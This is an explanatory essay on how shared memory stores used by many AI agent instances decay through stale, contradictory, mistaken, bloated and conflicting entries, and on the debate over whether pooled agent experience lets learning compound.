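# How shared AI agent memories decay, and whether that limits what agents can learn together

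## What a shared agent memory is and how it goes bad without an attacker

An AI agent is a language model that uses tools to take actions, such as running commands and editing files, and reads the results before choosing its next step. One company can run thousands of copies of the same model at once. Each running copy, called an agent instance, has the same weights, which are the numbers set during training that determine how the model responds to text. A shared memory store is a collection of written entries, kept outside the weights, that many agent instances read and write so that one can use what another has found. Such stores are now ordinary products. The code-hosting company GitHub (2026) describes the one behind its Copilot coding agents, and Anthropic's *Using agent memory* documents another, a folder of text files that many sessions of its Claude models can open.

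### Why agents forget

A model's weights do not change while it works, so whatever an instance learns during a task exists only in its context window, the text (instructions, tool outputs, the model's own earlier steps) that the model reads each time it produces more. The window has a limited size, and its contents are lost when the session ends. The next session starts from the same weights and a fresh window. *Memory as Middleware for Self-Improving AI Agents* (Jayaram, Isahagian and colleagues at IBM Research, 2026) gives the example of a coding assistant that spends an hour discovering that a project needs a particular build flag, then has to discover it again in the next session. Running copies side by side does not by itself solve this. *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* (Carlini) describes sixteen instances working on one program. Each new session began with no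 context and had to orient itself using progress files that earlier sessions had left.

In *Always-On Agents*, Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026) point out one advantage of forgetting. When every task starts clean, a designer only has to check the current prompt and tool calls, because nothing from the past can do harm. Agents with a memory store lose that protection in exchange for being able to use experience from earlier tasks.

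### The cycle of writing and reading

In GitHub's example of how a memory entry is shared, a Copilot agent reviewing a code change notices that the same version number appears in the client library, the server and the documentation, and must match in all three. The agent's trajectory is the full record of what it saw, did and obtained during that run.

The agent then calls a storage tool to create an entry with four fields: a subject, a fact, citations to the three lines of code that support it, and a reason for remembering it. In other systems, a second model reads the working agent's finished trajectory and creates the entries instead.

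Next, the store indexes the entry, filing it under whatever later searches will use, such as the project name, a date, a file path, or a numerical representation of its meaning. A well-designed store also records the entry's provenance, meaning who wrote it, when, and from what evidence. Some stores use consolidation, in which a model rewrites many entries into fewer, more general ones.

Some days later, another instance starts a task in the same project. The system selects which entries to show it, a step called retrieval. GitHub's early version simply put the project's most recent entries into the prompt. The new instance reads the entry and opens the cited lines to check that they still support it. If they do, and its task is to change the version number in one place, it changes the other two as well. After the check, it may also store a correction if the code contradicts the entry, or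 store the same entry again to refresh its date.

So the cycle closes on itself. A survey, *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* (2026), puts this into two equations:

aₜ = π(xₜ, R(Mₜ, xₜ), gₜ)

Mₜ₊₁ = U(Mₜ, xₜ, aₜ, oₜ, rₜ)

In the first, the model π chooses an action aₜ based on its current input xₜ, its goals gₜ, and what the reading procedure R retrieves from the store Mₜ. In the second, the writing procedure U updates the store using the input, the action, the feedback oₜ from the environment and any reward rₜ. The store therefore affects the action, which in turn affects the next version of the store. The survey describes a single agent. When many instances share one store, Mₜ also contains everything the other instances have written, and each instance acts on it.

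### What agents store, and how they find it again

The rawest kind of entry is a whole trajectory. It is faithful, but *Don't Just Trust Your Memory* (Lee, Choi and colleagues, 2026) points out that it is too long to reread before every decision. A fact is much shorter, such as "the tests need a local database". A lesson is advice that a model has drawn from one or more trajectories, such as "check the log before restarting the server". A skill is a reusable procedure, written as instructions or code, and a collection of skills is called a skill library.

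Different types of memory need different upkeep. Jayaram and colleagues note that facts need updating, procedures need merging as experience accumulates, and a record of a past run never changes. The type of memory also affects the damage a bad entry can do. Ding and colleagues observe that the model may weigh a recalled fact as evidence, whereas the agent runs a recalled skill. The same experience can also be stored in different places. *Experience Rot* (2026) distinguishes four: the running conversation, a notes file that goes into the next session's prompt, a few entries retrieved from such a file, and a script that the agent wrote, together with its note.

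There are three common ways to choose what an agent reads. The simplest is to put everything in the prompt, as Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code, does with a project's main instruction file at the start of each session. No entry is left out this way, but irrelevant entries take up room too. Anthropic advises keeping each file under 200 lines because the model follows longer ones less reliably.

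Similarity search can handle far larger stores. Software converts each entry and the current task into lists of numbers, giving similar numbers to texts with similar meanings, then returns the few entries closest to the task. But AAIF's *Agent memory*, an overview of current designs, warns that this search can return something related that lacks the exact information the agent needs, and that a plain keyword search often works better for file names, version numbers and error codes.

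The third way is browsing. The agent gets a short index and opens the files it chooses, much as a programmer would. *Harness engineering* (Lopopolo, 2026), from OpenAI, describes a software product written entirely by agents. The product's instruction file is about a hundred lines long and serves mainly as a map to a larger folder of documents. Browsing keeps the prompt small, but it depends on the agent suspecting that there is something to look up.

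### Five kinds of decay

Suppose thirty instances of one model maintain an online shop's software and share notes about it. An attacker could poison these notes by planting entries to steer later agents, but that is a separate security problem. The notes can also go bad in at least five ways when nobody means any harm.

In March an instance notes that the command "make test" runs all the tests. In June another instance moves half of the tests elsewhere, so the command now runs only the remaining half and still reports success. The March note has become a stale entry, one that was true when written but no longer is, though its text has not changed. Entries go stale between indexing and retrieval, so careful writing cannot prevent it. GitHub mentions a related case in which an agent records a convention it saw on one branch, a parallel version of the code. The developers may later change or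 abandon that branch, leaving a note that describes a version of the project that never came to exist.

In July an instance notices the missing tests and writes that the full suite needs "make test-all". If the March note is still there, the store now contains a contradiction. *Governed Shared Memory for Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Margalit, Cohen-Inger and colleagues, 2026) says that agents that read both entries have no principled way to choose between them. Anthropic warns Claude Code users that if two instructions contradict each other, the model "may pick one arbitrarily". Such contradictions enter at writing and indexing, when a new entry goes in without retiring the one it replaces.

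An ordinary database would have overwritten the old value. *MoM* (2026), a paper on memory design, gives three reasons why that is hard in a shared agent memory. First, a database row has a fixed key, so the software can tell that two values belong to the same thing. With notes, a model has to infer from the wording that two sentences concern the same command. Second, the language model that writes the notes may retire the wrong one. Third, the model that reads them has a limited context window, so it cannot scan the whole store to find out which notes are still in force.

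Some entries are bad from the day an agent writes them. For example, an instance fails to release a new version of the shop, switches off the cache, tries again and succeeds. It records the lesson "switch off the cache before a release", but the first attempt failed because of a brief network fault. Lee and colleagues trace such errors to thin evidence. A trajectory usually comes with a single label, success or failure, which doesn't show which of the many actions caused the outcome or under which conditions, so whoever draws the lesson has to guess both.

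A wrong guess about the conditions produces an overgeneralised lesson, which is valid in some circumstances but leaves them out. Suppose an instance finds that it can safely repeat a failed request to the payment company when the request only asks for an order's status. It writes "always repeat failed payment requests", and a later reader repeats a request to charge a customer, who pays twice. AAIF gives a milder case, in which an agent mistakes a temporary constraint on a project for a standing requirement. False and overgeneralised lessons both arise at writing, but they need different repairs. A false lesson should be deleted, while an overgeneralised one needs its missing condition added. A reader can also cause errors by applying a properly worded lesson to the wrong case.

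By autumn the shop's store has four thousand notes. Forty are about testing, and most of those are near-duplicates. This is bloat, and it does damage even if every note is correct. It builds up as entries are added and causes harm at retrieval, in ways that depend on how the agents read. If everything goes into the prompt, the notes crowd out the task itself, as Lopopolo reports happened in an early attempt to keep all guidance in one big file. In a similarity search, distractors (entries that resemble the useful one) can take its place among the few results. Jayaram and colleagues imagine a one-line preference, "always target Java 11", that is still stored but stops surfacing after a week because wordy tool records outnumber it. An agent that browses from an index may not see all of it. For example, Claude Code loads only the first 200 lines or 25 kilobytes of its own index of notes, whichever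 comes first. Some stores also fill up, and Anthropic's accepts no new entries beyond 10,000.

The fifth kind, the write conflict, arises at the writing step and needs at least two writers. Suppose two instances open the shop's release notes in the same minute. One adds a line about a database change, the other adds a line about a certificate that expires in August, and each saves the whole file. The second save replaces the first, so the line about the database is lost although nobody deleted it, which is called a lost update. Carlini saw the same thing happen to program code when all sixteen instances ran into one bug, each fixed it, and they overwrote each other's changes. In a semantic conflict, two instances choose different names for the same setting at the same moment and record them in separate entries. Both entries survive, but no reader can follow both. Unlike with the two notes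 about the tests, neither entry is an older version that should be replaced. Databases have long had methods for handling lost updates, known as concurrency control.

### What sharing adds

All of these except the write conflict can happen to a single agent with a private notebook, but sharing multiplies the effect. If a wrong entry wastes ten minutes each time it is read, one agent reading it once a day loses ten minutes a day, and thirty agents lose five hours between them. The time saved by a correct entry multiplies in the same way, so the number of readers does not by itself determine whether sharing helps or harms.

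A wrong lesson can spread when agents copy it. An instance reads the lesson about the cache, switches it off, and releases the new version without trouble, as it would have done anyway. It then writes an entry saying that it switched off the cache and the release succeeded, which looks like independent confirmation of the first note. The survey's warning that one bad write can pollute a store for many steps downstream refers to this loop. The error can also spread outside the store. Lopopolo found that coding agents imitate patterns already present in a project, including poor ones, so a bad lesson that has shaped some code can reach agents that never read the note. Copying is harmless when the entry is correct, but cleaning up a wrong entry requires finding everything derived from it, because deleting the original doesn't remove the rest.

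Tracing those descendants requires provenance, a record of where each entry came from. Sharing a memory makes provenance both more necessary and easier to lose. Jayaram and colleagues list the possible writers to a store as the agent itself, another agent, a user, and an organisation setting policy. Once all their contributions are lines of text in one collection, an agent's guess can look exactly like a rule the project's owners approved.

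### The no-memory baseline

Testing whether a store helps requires a no-memory baseline, which is the same agent's result on the same tasks without the store. A recall test checks whether agents can find what they have stored, but it doesn't show whether acting on it helps. Comparing two memory systems shows which is better, but both might be worse than no memory. A high success rate also proves little, because a capable model solves many tasks unaided.

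Even then the average can mislead. Suppose an agent solves 60 tasks out of 100 alone and 70 with a store. Perhaps the store rescued 10 of the 40 failures and did no harm. Or perhaps it rescued 16 and spoiled 6 tasks that the agent used to solve. Lee and colleagues therefore measure two rates:

Gain = Pr(success with memory | failure without)

Regression = Pr(failure with memory | success without)

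In the first case the gain is 25% and the regression is zero; in the second they are 40% and 10%. If b is the share of tasks that the agent solves alone, the store changes the overall success rate by (1 − b) × gain − b × regression, which is ten percentage points in both cases. Regression matters more for good agents. At b = 90%, a regression of 5% cancels a gain of 45%, because the agent has nine times as many successes to lose as failures to fix.

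Agents also vary from run to run, so even without a store, a second attempt will fail some tasks that the first solved and solve some that it failed. To allow for this, Lee and colleagues take the majority outcome of three no-memory runs as the reference, then run the agent without memory three more times and count the changes. Only regression beyond that level can be attributed to the store. *MemDev-Bench* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026), which tests coding agents on the histories of real software projects, calls the same two kinds of change Rescue and Harm, but counts them as shares of all the tasks tested. Rescue minus Harm is therefore the change in the overall success rate. Like Lee and colleagues, Chen and Liu's team make fresh no-memory runs, separate from those they used to select the tasks. They also require every past task in the store to predate the new one and not give away its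 solution, since otherwise an apparent gain may come from a leaked answer.

The five kinds of decay should affect these rates differently. A lost update lowers gain because it removes information that would have helped an agent reading the memory. Stale facts and wrong lessons can raise regression by misleading an agent on tasks it would have managed without the memory. Bloat can lower gain by burying an entry the agent needs, or raise regression by distracting an agent that needed no help.

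## The argument that pooled experience compounds

A person who learns something at work can't pass it on quickly. New employees spend months or years picking up what their colleagues already know, and when they leave, they take much of it with them. Copies of an AI model might avoid this limit, and some writers expect that to matter more than how clever any single copy is. Dwarkesh Patel, who hosts a podcast about AI, has argued this in a series of essays since January 2025.

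### One learner in every job

In the Dwarkesh Podcast's *What fully automated firms will look like*, Patel imagines a company in which AIs as capable as people do all the work and managing. He argues that their collective advantages have "nothing to do with raw IQ". People are slow to learn from each other because "biological brains don't allow information to be copy-pasted". In Patel's company, a central model sends out copies of itself to write code, talk to customers and run departments, then takes back what they have learned. It might do this through written summaries, direct exchange of internal representations, or edits to its weights. A shared memory store is therefore only one of the routes Patel considers, and he doubts that written notes can carry most skills.

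Patel credits such firms with "massive population size and perfect knowledge transfer", and draws on the anthropologist Joseph Henrich, who describes societies as collective brains whose inventiveness depends largely on how freely information moves between minds and across generations. Patel adds that larger populations have historically come up with ideas faster. But Patel assumes that knowledge transfer would be perfect, and was only 25% sure that the essay roughly described how such firms would work.

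In a June 2025 essay for the Dwarkesh Podcast, Patel extended the idea from one firm to the whole economy. Copies of a model would do different jobs, learn from them as people do, and "amalgamate their learnings across all their copies". A single AI would in effect be learning every job in the world at once, and might become superintelligent even if its algorithms didn't improve. Patel calls this a "broadly deployed intelligence explosion". It depends on continual learning, which is the ability to keep improving on the job. Patel gave even odds that AI would match people at continual learning by 2032.

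The newsletter writer Zvi Mowshowitz answered that essay point by point in *Dwarkesh Patel on Continual Learning*. He disputes its account of what stands in the way of AI progress more than its view of where AI is heading, and would bet on an earlier date than 2032. He argues that companies will put far more effort into training AI workers once it pays, and will then "have the results available to be copied".

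Patel (2025), in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, describes the pooling in more detail, and credits the idea to the researcher Beren Millidge. In his account, specialised agents do jobs and bring what they have learned back to a "hive mind" model. That model absorbs it in batches by distillation, which means training one model to reproduce what others can do.

Pooled experience would matter less if a laboratory could teach its models the same things without deploying them. Reed (2026), in *The Goodhart Singularity*, argues that for most tasks it cannot. The internet is full of advice about negotiating or running a company, but has few step-by-step records of anyone doing it. Reed argues that simulation can't fill the gap either, because no one knows what customers and rivals will do until someone deals with them. If Reed is right, much of what a more capable AI would need to know can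 only come from the experience of deployed agents.

### Numbers and speed

The argument is also part of an older debate about whether AIs no cleverer than people could still outmatch humanity by being more numerous and faster. *Superintelligence 5*, a summary of part of Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, lists the hardware advantages of a digital mind, including components ten million times faster than neurons. In his essay on firms, Patel argues from numbers, asking what Google would do with a million AI software engineers, each as skilled as its best. Debaters have since come to assume this point. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, Patel (2026) refers in passing to future AIs that "swamp humans in population size and cognitive power". His guests, Daniel Kokotajlo and Ege Erdil, disagreed about how soon AIs would surpass every human expert. Erdil put the chance of an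 intelligence explosion doing this before 2029 at around 20%, and Kokotajlo put it at more than 50%.

Pooling experience would let a huge, fast AI workforce learn as one, so that each member didn't have to learn the job separately. In a reply to the June 2025 Dwarkesh Podcast essay, AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt estimated that a human lifetime involves perhaps 3 × 10²³ arithmetic operations of computation, and that training runs expected soon would use 10²⁷. At the brain's efficiency, one such run would have room for about 3,300 lifetimes of learning. Greenblatt infers that AIs probably won't match people's ability to learn from few examples without using more computation on each one. If learning takes that much computation, he adds, pooling might not produce superintelligence so quickly.

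### What has to be true for learning to compound

Three claims run together in these essays, and each needs its own evidence.

One reason is that findings spread, so no instance has to rediscover what another has found. At the online shop, a note that took one instance an hour to work out can save the other twenty-nine up to an hour each. For human work, Mowshowitz's post gives a model's estimate, which he finds reasonable, that people spend an hour learning for every two hours working. A firm with a thousand employees pays for much of the same learning a thousand times.

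More agents also find more. A thousand agents working for a day will run into situations that one agent would not meet in a year. But if they have the same tools and skill as that one agent, they find at most a thousand times as much as it would in a day, and less if many of them meet the same situations.

The remaining claim is that agents' past findings help them make new ones faster, and only this claim describes compounding. Suppose an instance at the shop discovers how to run the tests in one minute instead of an hour. Every later experiment becomes quicker, whatever it is about. A fleet that makes a steady 100 findings a month has 2,400 after two years. If each month's findings make the next month's work 10% faster, it has about 8,850, and the gap keeps widening as long as that 10% holds and there are things left to find.

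A shared store can easily spread findings among agents, and more agents can collect more of them, without any compounding. Thirty agents with a shared list of a thousand facts about the shop are much better informed than thirty without it, but they may be no quicker at finding fact 1,001. The two strengths in Patel's essay on firms, population size and perfect transfer, do not by themselves ensure that earlier findings help agents make new ones faster.

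Patel's clearest attempt at this argument is in the Dwarkesh Podcast's *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*, from June 2026. He imagines an agent at the end of 2027 that works beside someone for a week. If the person gives the week a thumbs up, the base model absorbs what the agent learned and gets better at tasks close to those it was originally trained on. The next round of agents can then take on tasks a little further out, and so get experience that the previous model was not competent enough to get. Each later round builds on the one before it in the same way.

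Pooled experience compounds only if skills carry over to neighbouring tasks, and Reed's essay casts some doubt on that. To Reed, AI systems seem to get good at whatever they practise, one thing at a time, which is why a model can outscore law graduates in an exam and still be far from practising law. Reed expects the next phase of progress to be "a grind of deployment, customer discovery, and real-world data collection". That supports the idea that more agents in more jobs learn more, but it gives little reason to think that learning one job speeds up learning the next.

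Patel also makes a commercial version of the argument in the Dwarkesh Podcast's *8 Predictions for the Era of Continual Learning*, from August 2026. He predicts that "the returns to being ahead will accelerate" because the best model will attract the most demanding work, learn from it, and improve further. This loop depends on attracting customers, and could continue even if each piece of experience taught the model no more than the last. Eight months earlier, Patel had not expected the leader to pull away like this, because rivals would soon copy the first lab to make headway on continual learning, and because earlier supposed self-reinforcing advantages, such as user engagement, had done little to reduce competition.

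Patel has since changed the main basis of his forecast. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026), he expects AIs to at least match the best human experts in every field by 2030, mainly because AIs will automate AI research. That work fits the definition of compounding well, since a better learning algorithm speeds up whatever comes after it. Patel cites the evaluation organisation METR, which found that Anthropic's progress on well-scoped tasks was twice as fast as a year before, probably mostly because of its use of AI. The finding shows AI speeding up work on AI, but it does not isolate the effect of agents sharing experience. Patel has changed his mind less about ordinary jobs. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026), he says GPT-6 can solve famous open problems in mathematics, "but it can't be my video editor".

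### How quickly agents run out of new problems

Even with perfect sharing, agents that do similar work will increasingly meet problems that the store already covers. A simple calculation shows how fast. Suppose a line of work contains M different problems, all equally likely to come up, and the agents have n encounters between them. A given encounter misses a given problem with probability 1 − 1/M, so all n of them miss it with probability (1 − 1/M)ⁿ, which is close to e^(−n/M) when M is large. The expected number of distinct problems met is therefore about

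M(1 − e^(−n/M))

For M = 10,000 this gives:

| Encounters | Distinct problems met | Chance that the next encounter is new |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | about 950 | 90% |
| 10,000 | about 6,300 | 37% |
| 100,000 | nearly all | 1 in 22,000 |

Almost all of the first thousand encounters are informative, but the last ninety thousand add only about 3,700 problems. A fleet of 100,000 agents would get through the whole table after one task each. After that, adding agents would get more work done, but the fleet would learn almost nothing from them.

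Patel expected something like this in the December 2025 essay. He thought the first thousand AI consultants would each learn a great deal and the next thousand less, and he doubted that the millionth would see anything very important that the other 999,999 had missed. He suggested that learning might follow a power law in the number of instances. Gains would then continue, but each further improvement of the same proportion would require multiplying the number of instances by the same factor, such as ten.

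Some replies dispute the fixed M. A reader of the Dwarkesh Podcast essay grants that consulting may not have a very long tail of rare problems, but thinks many jobs do. The reader expects that in AI research, even the billionth copy would see important things the others had not.

The formula can be adapted to a long tail of rare problems. Suppose half of all encounters come from the 10,000 common problems and half from a million rare ones. After 100,000 encounters, the agents have met over 99% of the common problems but only about 5% of the rare ones. Each rare problem comes up only once in two million encounters. Thirty agents doing ten tasks a day each would need a note about it only once in about eighteen years, and by then the note would probably be stale. A fleet with a million encounters a day would use the same note every two days. Rare lessons are therefore worth storing mainly for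 very large populations, which is an argument for pooling on a large scale.

The other reply is that M itself grows. According to Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*, Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, and his former student Khurram Javed argue that the world is so much more complex than any agent that the agent's approximations need continual updating. They call this the "big world hypothesis". If so, learning would never finish. But if new problems arrive from outside at a fixed rate, a large fleet soon catches up and can then learn only about as fast as they arrive, and doubling the number of agents would hardly change that. Some of what the agents learn also only replaces knowledge that has gone out of date. When someone moves half of the shop's tests, the agents have to learn the new locations, but they are no more capable afterwards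 than they were before the move.

Growth in M helps the case for compounding only when the agents' own progress causes it. This happens in Patel's picture of agents moving on to adjacent tasks, because a more capable model gets harder work, which contains problems that nobody would have given to its predecessor. Learning can then speed up overall even as it saturates in one kind of job, if the agents reach new kinds of work before they exhaust the old ones.

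### Decay as a running cost

People who expect pooled learning to succeed generally treat the decay of written memory as a maintenance problem, like software upkeep. Mowshowitz, for example, replied to Patel's complaint that Claude Code would undo an optimisation it had worked out with Patel, because its summary of the session left out the reason for it. He suggested writing the reason in a comment beside the code, as human programmers do, so that the model would see it whenever it considered a change. He didn't know whether this worked yet, but thought that it "totally should", and that perhaps ten such tricks together would deal with most of the problem.

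*Prosaic Continual Learning* adds a reason to expect the upkeep of shared memory to become less of a burden as the models doing it improve. Newer models already use written memory more successfully than older ones. Writing notes for a later instance also takes much the same skill as summarising a long session in order to continue it, which the leading labs already train for.

The labour is also easy to supply. Suppose a company with a thousand instances assigns fifty of them, 5% of its working capacity, to checking and correcting the store. If the store makes the other 950 instances 10% more productive, they do as much as 1,045 would without it, which is more than the original thousand could do.

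This reasoning depends on maintainers being able to tell good entries from bad ones with reasonable effort. They often can when an entry states a fact about code, since an agent can open the cited lines, as GitHub's agents do. The shop's false lesson about switching off the cache before a release is harder to check. To find the mistake, an agent has to release with the cache on, probably more than once, and somebody has to accept the risk that the lesson was right.

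## Two arguments against relying on shared written memory

People who doubt that shared notes will compound have two different reasons. The first is that notes decay, and a growing store of them eventually does more harm than good. The second is that even perfect notes can't hold the part of experience that makes someone good at a job. If the problem is decay, a company should spend more on upkeep, but that spending will achieve little if notes can't hold skill.

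### The argument from decay

Different steps of this argument come from different researchers. The first step is that an agent that records a lesson often has no way to check it. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs*, point out that memory systems use the same model to write and monitor lessons, and they suspect that this is unreliable.

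Xiong, Lin and colleagues (2025) provide experimental evidence that bears closely on this diagnosis in *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents*. They ran three agents, mostly on the small model GPT-4o-mini, and varied which finished tasks were stored as examples for later ones. In a driving task, an agent with 180 fixed examples from the training data succeeded 41% of the time. When it also stored everything it did, its success rate fell to 32%. When a language model chose what to store, the rate was only 37%, but storing only results close to the known right answer raised it to 51%. The model was a better judge on questions about hospital records, where its choices raised accuracy from 17% to 31%, so how well a model can check its own work evidently depends on the task.

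Entries that were correct when written later go out of date. Suppose the shop's agents write 100 correct notes a month, and 5% of the notes that are still valid go stale each month. The number of valid notes levels off near 2,000, when 100 go stale each month, but the total number of notes, including stale ones, keeps growing. After five years the store holds 6,000 notes, of which only about 1,900 are still valid. Ten times as many writers would produce ten times as many valid notes and ten times as many stale ones, so a reader would be no more likely to pick a valid one.

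This calculation assumes that old notes are never removed, but many systems do remove them. *Memory in the Age of AI Agents* (2025), a survey, describes memory stores that resolve conflicts between entries and delete entries that are old, rarely used or uninformative. The argument still holds if such rules often fail to remove the right notes. Deleting notes by age removes true ones along with false ones, and a rule that keeps popular notes will keep an outdated one about a command that everybody uses.

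Consolidation merges duplicates and shrinks the store, but Zhang and colleagues found that the rewriting also loses useful details and introduces spurious rules. They suggest that each new version builds on the mistakes of the one before. The lost detail is often the condition under which a lesson holds. Even if each rewrite has a 98% chance of keeping a given detail, the detail has only about a 13% chance of surviving a hundred rewrites. If every finished task triggers a rewrite, thirty agents sharing a memory will reach a hundred rewrites much sooner than one agent would.

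Readers then pass the errors on. Xiong and colleagues found that when a new task closely resembles a stored one, the agent's output tends to resemble the stored output too, mistakes included. If that output goes into the store, the mistake has a second copy. How far this spreads depends on two numbers. Let e be the chance that an agent's new entry contains a fresh mistake, and c the chance that reading a wrong entry makes the agent's own entry wrong. If p is the share of wrong entries in the store, a new entry is wrong with a probability of roughly e + cp, and the share settles at

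p = e / (1 − c)

If agents introduce new errors at a rate of 5% (e), the share of wrong entries (p) settles at 10% when they copy half the mistakes they read (c = 0.5), and at 50% when they copy 90% of them (c = 0.9). Copying can multiply the error rate many times, but it doesn't by itself make the whole store wrong unless agents copy nearly every mistake they read.

A store can contain many errors and still help if its good entries help more than its bad ones hurt, so none of this yet shows that more experience makes a store worse. Zhang and colleagues have direct evidence that the harm can come to outweigh the benefit. In their experiments, memory helped at first, then helped less as the model kept rewriting it, and sometimes left the model doing worse than it did with no memory. In one case, a model repeatedly rewrote its notes on the correct solutions to a set of puzzles it had solved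 unaided, and then failed nearly half of them.

That result is stronger evidence against rewriting memories than against pooling them. When the same researchers kept the raw trajectories instead, agents did about as well as with the rewriting methods tested. The researchers don't consider this a lasting solution, because raw records grow without limit and agents will eventually have to generalise from them. Agents that keep raw records to avoid bad rewrites therefore have to search an ever larger store.

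The other main reply is to be more selective about what the memory keeps. Xiong and colleagues found that agents scored about ten percentage points higher on average when records were added selectively and unhelpful ones were deleted than when everything was stored. But their strictest filter used an answer key, which deployed agents rarely have. The lack of an answer key also limits the optimists' point that a company can easily assign more instances to upkeep, because fifty instances of the same model may all approve the same mistake.

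### The argument from the medium

Patel's objection would apply even if upkeep worked perfectly. In his August 2026 essay for the Dwarkesh Podcast, he imagines an endless series of students who have never played the saxophone. Each reads any notes left by earlier students, plays only once, and adds notes on how it went. Patel argues that no text they could write together would let the next student play well on her first attempt, because "at some point, you have to accumulate the experience into the brain". He expects the same to be true of many skills that AIs will need at work.

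In the first version of the example, on the Dwarkesh Podcast (2025), a teacher sent each student away at the first mistake and refined the instructions for the next student. The 2026 version allows any number of students and any text, so one can no longer answer that the teacher should write better instructions.

In a November 2026 essay, Patel brought his forecast forward to 2030. He based the new date on fast progress in mathematics and the automation of AI research, neither of which depends on notes working any better. Eleven days later, in his reply to objections, he repeated that models lack basic learning abilities and that this holds back their productivity. He seems to think that this obstacle still exists but that research will remove it sooner than he had expected.

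The saxophone example fits language models less well than it fits students. A student can't pass on the changes that practice makes to her brain, but a model's practice changes only what is in its context window, which software can copy exactly. A fresh instance that reads the complete record of a session is in the same position as the instance that produced it. In 2025 Patel himself described writing an essay with a model that began to make good suggestions once he had rewritten the first few paragraphs, then lost what it had learned about his style when the session ended. All of that was in the transcript, but a short summary would probably have left most of it out. A memory entry can also be a program, which works whether or not its reader could have written it.

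So text can carry whatever a model with fixed weights learns within one session. The argument from the medium therefore applies only to skills that take more experience than fits in a context window, or that a model can't learn from its context however much it reads.

Xu, Dai and Zhang (2026), in *Contextual Agentic Memory is a Memo, Not True Memory*, give a mathematical argument about skills of the latter kind. Suppose a job involves k basic concepts that combine in pairs, according to a rule that the model did not learn in training. There are N = k(k − 1)/2 pairs, and the store contains worked examples of n of them. The agent gets those right by looking them up. For any other pair it has to infer the rule from the examples it retrieves, and it succeeds at most a fraction a of the time. Its overall accuracy is then at most n/N + (1 − n/N)a, so to reach a target accuracy t it needs

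n ≥ N(t − a) / (1 − a)

With 100 concepts there are 4,950 pairs. If a, the accuracy on pairs without a stored example, is 60% and the target accuracy across all pairs is 90%, the store needs at least 3,713 worked examples, or three quarters of all the pairs. With 200 concepts it needs nearly 15,000. A model whose weights change can learn the rule itself, and if the rule is simple enough, the number of examples it needs grows much more slowly or not at all.

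The result depends heavily on *a*. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that the bound disappears if an agent can read a few examples and then get 90% of unseen pairs right. They expect *a* to stay low in areas such as specialised engineering standards and companies' own legal conventions, but they have not tested this on leading models with equal computing budgets. They would give up the claim about performance for any field where a fixed model with notes consistently matched an updated one on new combinations. They also argue that notes leave the model itself unchanged, so it loses whatever it gained when the notes are gone. That is true by definition, but it matters little to an agent that always has its notes.

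Xu and colleagues take a milder position than Patel. They accept that a written rule can generalise to new cases, and they recommend notes for facts that change or that someone may later need to delete. Experiments so far have had mixed results. In one that Xu and colleagues cite, training an agent's reflections into its weights worked better than storing them outside the model. In *Externalise the Memory* (2026), however, retrieval with fixed weights worked far better than training the same memory into the model.

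### More context or new weights

Nathan Lambert, a researcher at the Allen Institute for AI, answered Patel's 2025 essay in his newsletter, Interconnects. He argued that continual learning as Patel describes it is "a systems problem rather than a learning problem". In his view, models already adapt quickly to the context they are given, but hardly anyone gives them enough. He knew of nobody who had put all the relevant context of their job into a form a model could easily use. Everything he had published in the newsletter came to about 500,000 tokens (the word fragments that models process) by a model's estimate. That would fit into an existing context window, but he had never tried putting it there. He expected models to handle such material better in 2026, and expected something that felt like rapid adaptation in 2027. He thought the resulting systems would look indistinguishable from ones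 that learn continually, though they wouldn't learn as people do.

This answers the complaint about lossy summaries well, but works less well where a skill takes more experience than the window can hold. In his June 2026 essay for the Dwarkesh Podcast, Patel objects that fitting six months of work into the context window takes too much memory. In Llama 3 70B, an older open model he uses as an example, each token in the context takes 320 kilobytes, so a million tokens would need 320 gigabytes. He estimates that training, by comparison, stores less than a tenth of a bit per token. He grants that researchers already have many working ideas for compressing the context.

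Lambert's answer also relies on retrieval to find the right material, which stale entries and distractors make harder. He concedes that learning from context may not lead to superintelligence, and that harder skills, such as those needed for original biological research, will take further training. If he is right, notes could make agents very well informed about their jobs without making their learning compound.

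Another reply is that although notes may never be enough, a company could regularly retrain its model on what all the instances have done. New instances would then start with what earlier ones learned already in their weights. One commenter on the 2025 Dwarkesh Podcast essay, who co-wrote the forecasting scenario *AI 2027*, imagines such training runs happening every week and eventually every day. Greenblatt's reply to the same essay describes an AI that judges whether its work has gone well or badly and adjusts its weights accordingly, much as he thinks people's brains learn. Current models are worse than people at judging their own work and learn less from each example, but he considers these differences of degree, and both are shrinking.

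This is close to the distillation Patel has in mind, in which the base model learns to make the same predictions as a copy that has been through a long session. The difficulty is that training needs many examples. Patel notes that the code-completion model in the programming tool Cursor learns from over 400 million requests a day, all with the same objective. Pooling across instances can supply that many examples of a situation that thousands of them encounter, but not of how one particular shop works.

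Retraining can also cause catastrophic forgetting, which Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* describes as new training overwriting what a model already knows. Sholto Douglas of Anthropic predicted a satisfying solution to continual learning in 2026. Bing Liu, who wrote a textbook on the subject, told Transformer that one widely praised new design was probably just making models "forget a little bit less".

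The first step in the argument from decay also applies to retraining. If nobody can tell which lessons are wrong, the wrong ones go into the weights too. Xu and colleagues warn that errors there may be harder to inspect and reverse than a bad entry in a database.

### Where the three views part

People who expect pooled experience to compound, people who expect it to decay and people who distrust notes altogether disagree on seven questions:

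1. How much damage do bad entries do? An agent may see that a note is stale or wrong and ignore it, or it may follow the note into a failure that it would have avoided alone.
2. Does rewriting ruin a store, or does only careless rewriting do so?
3. Does growth defeat retrieval? Keeping every record avoids lossy rewrites, but it helps only if agents can still find the one they need.
4. Can the work of many simultaneous writers be reconciled without losing entries or leaving instructions that clash?
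5. Does pooling pay in practice? Agents with a shared store have to beat the no-memory baseline, and it is a further question whether their gains compound.
6. How much can upkeep recover, especially when the checker knows no more than the writer did?
7. Are weights a better home for experience than notes? Patel's objection depends mainly on this one, since he could grant that upkeep works perfectly and still hold that the agents haven't learned to play.

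## What outdated and contradictory facts do to an agent

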